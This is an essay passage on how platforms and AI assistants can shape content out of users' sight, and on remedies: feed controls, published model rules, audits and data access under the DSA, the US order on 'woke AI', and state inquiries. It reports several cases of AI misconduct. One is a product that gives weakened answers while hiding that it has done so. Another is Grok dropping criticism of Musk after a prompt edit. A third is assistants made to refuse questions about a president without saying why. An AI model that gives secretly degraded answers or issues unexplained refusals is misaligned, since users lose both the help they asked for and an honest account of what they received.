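Feed controls let people make different choices, whereas notes give everyone the same correction. Facebook, Instagram and X all offer a feed limited to accounts the user follows, and most platforms let people mute words or mark a post as "not interested". These signals can affect what people see. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to the chance that a user would react negatively to a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* concludes that users could improve their feeds by spending some time training the software on what they didn't want, but that clearer controls would be far better.

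Third-party filters go further by letting an outside group sort posts. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, users can subscribe to feeds and labelling services that other people run. A parent might choose a filter from a children's charity, and someone who distrusts Meta and X might prefer one from a newspaper or a church. The reader knows about the filter and can switch it off, so the platform is no longer hiding posts without the reader's knowledge. People whose posts are hidden still lose readers without learning why.

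Reliable figures on how many people use these controls are scarce. Community Notes gives a rough idea of how few people do optional work on a platform. X has hundreds of millions of users, but Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted about 605,000 people who had rated a note in the past month and around 40,000 who had written one. Choosing a filter takes less effort than rating notes, so more people might do it, but they would first have to find the setting and care enough to change it. Running a filter also costs money, and some kinds would need access to what their subscribers read.

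### Asking both sides to judge an assistant

A crowd can't attach a note to an AI assistant's answer, because only one person sees it. A general warning is easy to add but may achieve little, judging by the one that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested.

A company could instead recruit people from different sides to rate sample answers, and score the answers as X scores notes. Westwood and colleagues' survey shows that collecting such ratings is practical. Finishing before a model's release would avoid the delays that weaken Community Notes. If the company chose the raters at random, a Telegram channel could not send its subscribers to vote.

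X's AI writer for Community Notes uses a version of Grok that the company trained on what raters had found helpful. An assistant could learn in the same way from ratings of its answers, though the task is harder because it has to reply to whatever people ask, while a note deals with one claim and can stay unpublished if raters don't find it helpful.

Suppose someone asks whether rent control increases the supply of housing. Most economists think it doesn't. If supporters of rent control reject an answer that reports this and opponents like it, the answer gets the same pattern of ratings as note A and fails. A model trained on such scores might learn to be vague about anything that upsets one side. Ratings from both sides are better suited to judging tone, omissions and the treatment of questions about values than to judging factual claims, which should be checked against evidence.

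Raters could also judge the rules the assistant follows. A rule such as "give the main arguments on each side of a question about values" covers thousands of answers, and people can judge it before they know whom it will help. But people agree on a rule more easily than on how to apply it, so raters should also see examples, preferably in pairs that swap the parties. If a rule allows a joke about a Republican senator, raters should also see what the assistant does when asked for one about a Democrat.

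### Letting users choose the style

An assistant can also let users choose its style, much as a platform lets them choose a feed. ChatGPT already has preset personalities. A user who finds its answers preachy could pick a blunter personality, and another could ask it to always include the best opposing argument. Users have less reason to suspect the company of imposing a style they chose themselves.

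Hall warned that personalised assistants could give each side the answers it likes. A conservative and a liberal who ask about the same tax cut could both get fluent, confident answers and end up disagreeing more. Demand for such assistants may be limited, since readers in Hall's surveys preferred unslanted answers. However, they were rating single answers from unnamed models, and people choosing a product may care more about which side it seems to favour.

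A company can reduce the risk by letting users change how an answer is presented but not its facts. Users could reasonably choose an answer's length, its tone and how many opposing arguments it includes, but not what it says about the effect of a tax cut on government revenue. The company could test this by asking the same factual questions in every style and comparing the figures and conclusions. Checking what each style leaves out would be harder, because a short answer has to omit something.

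A company that lets users choose still has to set a default. Many people will never open the settings, so the answers they get will have whatever slant the default has.

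## Published rules, outside audits and regulation as remedies

Most users keep an assistant's defaults, so it matters whether anyone outside the company can find out what those are. A company can tell users what it intends by publishing the rules behind the defaults. To check whether the product follows those rules, an outsider needs access to the product and sometimes to the company's records.

### Facebook's rulebook

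Before 2018, Facebook gave the public a short version of its rules, while its moderators worked from much longer guidelines. The Guardian published leaked parts of these guidelines in 2017. In April 2018, Facebook published a version of them itself and began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. Users could now look up the definition a moderator was supposed to have applied, and critics could argue about its wording.

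Facebook's published rules covered removal, and the company did not publish a list of the kinds of content it demoted until 2021. The rules also left out many of the moderators' working instructions. In December 2018 The New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of these instructions, some out of date or wrong. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed that a programme called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent accounts from normal enforcement. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the rules, because the difference was in how Facebook applied them. Facebook had told its Oversight Board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions, and the board later complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

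Publishing the guidelines did not visibly reassure people. Republicans' suspicion of political censorship was already high in Pew's first survey, about five weeks after Facebook published them, and it rose over the next two years. But few users probably read the guidelines, so this is a weak test.

### What three AI companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published rules for their assistants, but of different kinds.

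| | What it covers | Hidden agendas | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | How OpenAI wants its models to behave | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving things out | OpenAI publishes dated versions |
| Anthropic's constitution | The values and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have | Claude must not pursue hidden agendas | Anthropic publishes revised versions |
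| xAI's prompts | Instructions that Grok receives along with a question | Rules for Grok's answers, but no promise about xAI's own aims | GitHub records each change that xAI uploads |

OpenAI makes the most far-reaching promises about itself. It writes in the Model Spec that people should be able to see developers' explicit efforts to shape a model's behaviour, especially where civil liberties are at stake. Under the Spec, the model may give a partial answer but must not present a simplified one as its best attempt.

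The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule. Claude may decline to help without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining and should not give a weakened answer while pretending otherwise. Five months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits that did almost exactly what the rule prohibits on some requests. Anthropic could argue that Claude had broken no rule, because the constitution describes how Claude should choose to behave and the company imposed the limits itself, but users got the same weakened answer either way. A promise about the whole product, including filters and routing, would protect users better than a promise about the model's character.

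xAI's prompts are the most concrete of the three, since readers get the wording that Grok receives. They are useful only if xAI uploads all of them, which it failed to do in July 2025, and they reveal nothing about training.

Some content policies have no written text that a company could publish. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata points out that AI companies implement some policies "at the technical level" without formulating them as rules. Companies may also have internal rules that they don't publish. Reuters discovered in 2025 that Meta had loosened internal guidelines meant to stop its chatbots making racist statements or flirting with children, as Faddoul recalls in the Taipei Times.

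Outsiders can test a model against a published rule by asking it questions. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to 12 models from leading companies. The models' answers differed sharply in over 70,000 scenarios, and OpenAI's models were much more likely to break the company's published rules, the Model Spec, in those scenarios than in the others. But the three AI judges that checked the answers agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, partly because the Model Spec's wording allowed more than one reading.

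Such tests can reveal that a model breaks a clear rule with all users, but not whether the company intended it. There is also no good evidence that publishing these documents has made users trust assistants more.

### Transparency reports

Google began publishing transparency reports on government requests in 2010, and Facebook began reporting its removals in 2018. Such reports give a sense of scale but are hard to interpret. If a platform removes twice as many posts as in the previous quarter, users may have broken the rules more often, or its software may have caught a larger share of violations or flagged more innocent posts. The companies also choose many of the categories, which makes their figures hard to compare. Most voluntary reports cover demotion poorly or not at all.

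The figures may also be wrong. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that critics often question how reliable and complete the platforms' data are, and have long called for someone to verify them. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to check its figures, and in 2022 EY found them fairly stated. This gives some assurance that Meta counted correctly, but EY did not assess whether Meta was right to remove the posts.

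The DSA goes further by requiring companies, under Article 15, to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest services must report every six months. The law also created a public EU database of moderation decisions, which can be checked against the platforms' own transparency reports. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci did this for all 353 million decisions that eight large social platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's was the most inconsistent. Such comparisons can catch bad reporting, but they can't reveal a demotion that a platform left out of both the database and its report.

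### Audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company then has a month to set out how it will fix any problems or explain why it won't.

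Nineteen services published their first audits under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). In the second round, 19 services received negative opinions and only one received a fully positive one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Yet KPMG (2026) reports that 79% of opinions in that round were positive and 6% negative. KPMG probably counted opinions on separate duties, while Compact counted whole services, which fail if they fail any duty. A service with 40 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one would have a 92% chance of failing at least one. A negative overall opinion is therefore poor evidence of serious wrongdoing.

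A positive opinion can also mean little. The duties most relevant to hidden shaping are in Articles 34 and 35, which require very large services to assess and reduce risks to elections, free expression and other public interests. First-round auditors mainly checked whether a company had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Only X received a negative opinion on these two articles. The audits were least informative where regulators had the most doubts, because auditors gave no opinion on four companies that the European Commission was already investigating over these duties.

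Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked whether eight platforms let influencers declare paid posts, as the law requires. All eight passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the law required and some checked much less rigorously than others.

The companies' own risk assessments are public but often unhelpful. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, published by the digital-rights network EDRi, describes a review of assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Many ran to more than 100 pages but lacked the detail needed to understand the platforms' decisions.

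An auditor with full access could find a blacklist or an undisclosed filter, so audits can reveal more than outsiders can learn from their own accounts. But the DSA allows platforms to demote posts, so an auditor who finds a demotion system need only check that the company has met its duties, such as disclosure and risk assessment. That check would not tell users whether the platform favours one party.

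### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 lets independent researchers look for that answer themselves. They can request data already public on a service. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains that researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, including moderation records and logs of what users were shown. With both kinds of data, a researcher could check whether a platform had demoted similar posts from left and right equally often. Researchers who studied Twitter earlier had to guess at this from search results and view counts.

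Vetting is slow and demanding. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is one group's account of requesting TikTok data. The group waited about 80 working days for the Irish regulator's decision, and its request failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the regulator wanted more proof that the group would keep the data secure and was independent of commercial interests. Such checks protect users, whose private activity may be in the data, but they favour universities with lawyers and secure servers. A company can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

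By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). That month the Commission and national regulators met the companies to help get the first requests started (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In September *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that the research group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Data access could do more than any other measure here to make hidden shaping easier to detect, but that potential is still mostly unrealized.

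In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Regulation of this kind may not win over people who already suspect censorship. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, which includes some of the loudest critics of hidden moderation, published the Commission's reasoning as "the EU's full secret censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

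### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search feature averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. By the end of September the six-month average had risen to about 185.6 million (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*). The only other services in the category are Google Search and Bing (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

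OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors, and take steps to reduce them. It will also have to pay for yearly audits, give researchers access to data and keep a public record of its advertisements. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment when the duties begin, but Article 42 lets it wait to publish the assessment until three months after it receives the audit report. Earlier services published theirs more than a year after their duties began, and on the same timetable ChatGPT's would appear in 2028. By then, OpenAI could have replaced the models that the assessment describes.

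The company must also reassess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a law firm's analysis, expects this to be harder for AI companies, which change their models often and have little guidance. Nobody has settled whether an edited system prompt could count as such a feature. The answer matters a good deal for hidden shaping, because one added line made Grok leave out criticism of Musk.

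#### Whether ordinary chat is covered

*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts, including by searching the web. But ChatGPT often answers from its training alone. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that it searches for 46% of queries, and the software usually determines when it does. Someone who asks two questions about the same election could therefore get one answer that the law clearly covers and another that it may not.

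In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University says it is unclear whether the Commission will apply the Digital Services Act (DSA) to ChatGPT's search features or to the whole service. He thinks a deeper problem is that the DSA was written for companies that pass on other people's content, while ChatGPT generates its own.

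Lorente and Gardhouse favour the broad view, arguing that a model which answers from memory meets the same need as a search engine, and that the law should depend on what a service does rather than how it works. Article 34 offers a narrower route to the same result because it covers risks from a service's "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could qualify as one, but they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, which points the other way. According to Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), the Commission can investigate ChatGPT's functions and, "where applicable, any related system". That wording leaves open whether ordinary chat is covered.

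ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to enter this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, such as Grok. Users of two assistants that shape their answers in the same way may therefore have different legal protection.

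#### Rights that search users do not get

The designation gives regulators and researchers new powers but individual users few new rights. The table follows the articles as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022).

| Duty to users | Online platforms | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Describe restrictions in the terms of service (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Give a statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes | Disputed |
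| Handle complaints free of charge (Article 20) | Yes | No |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Yes | No |
| Avoid manipulative design (Article 25) | Yes | No |
| Explain the main criteria for recommendations (Article 27) | Yes | No |

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users, and lawyers disagree about whether search engines count. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they do, since search engines keep people's queries. They also argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform, because users can build and share their own versions of it. OpenAI already provides the form for reporting illegal content that Article 16 requires of hosting services, so it seems to accept that it is a hosting service for some of what it does.

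Winning that argument would give users limited help, because Article 17 covers only content that users provide, such as a shared chatbot that OpenAI takes down. Under the DSA, a user whose answer is weakened without notice can only hope that an auditor or researcher will notice the pattern, perhaps a year or two later.

### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, and its government has influenced AI models mainly as a buyer. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, neutral and non-partisan. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in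 its pictures. Google's Gemini did this in 2024, after the company tuned it to show a range of people and failed to exclude requests where that made no sense.

The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025, with a title that referred to increasing public trust in AI. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask sellers for documents such as the acceptable-use policy and the model's technical description, and for a way to report biased answers. They can also ask about system prompts and tests for political bias. If a seller breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the product. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause containing the neutrality rule. The draft clause would also bar AI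 systems from refusing work because of the seller's own discretionary policies.

Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for slanted tools. An official who uses an assistant to summarise public comments on a new rule could pass on its slant without noticing, and the commenters would never know. Like any large customer, a government is also entitled to specify what it buys. The order does not apply to private sales, and it lets sellers meet the neutrality condition partly by disclosing their prompts and specifications, which is a sensible way to address hidden influences on an assistant's answers.

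Critics reply that pressure for neutrality can easily become pressure for a viewpoint. The order's examples of dogma are diversity, equity and inclusion and ideas such as systemic racism, with none from the right. Officials who answer to the president decide whether a model complies. A company that fears losing federal work may adjust the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining a separate one is expensive. Conservatives made much the same objection to federal pressure on social media platforms in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

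In September 2025 the government agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each, two months after Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Advocacy groups had asked the budget office to bar Grok under the order. Other AI companies also got cheap agreements, so the deal doesn't prove favouritism, but it gave critics an argument that officials would not apply the rule evenly.

The order also mainly targets deliberate slant, but a model can lean left against its maker's wishes, as Gab's did. A seller could disclose every deliberate choice it made and still deliver a model that leans left. The required documents could help officials spot a partisan instruction, but they go to the agency, and the public sees them only if the agency or the seller publishes them. Republicans' confidence in AI companies has grown, probably more because of Trump's return to office than because of a purchasing rule that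 few people have heard of.

### Inquiries by Congress and the states

Investigators can demand documents that no user or auditor would see. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, asking whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI products. His committee's earlier inquiry had uncovered the White House emails to Facebook, so such inquiries can reveal hidden pressure. But what they look for depends on who runs them, and a committee led by Democrats would probably ask about the Trump administration instead.

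A state investigation that July began with much weaker evidence. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a test in which chatbots ranked Trump worst among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about how they had shaped the answers.

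A ranking of presidents is a matter of opinion, and one answer from each chatbot can't show that a company had interfered. Before demanding records, Bailey could have had his staff ask the question 100 times, repeat the test with other presidents and subjects, and publish the results. That would have taken little work and given the companies something specific to explain. A company that receives a legal threat over one unflattering answer can more easily avoid the dispute by making its assistant refuse questions about the president, without telling anyone why.
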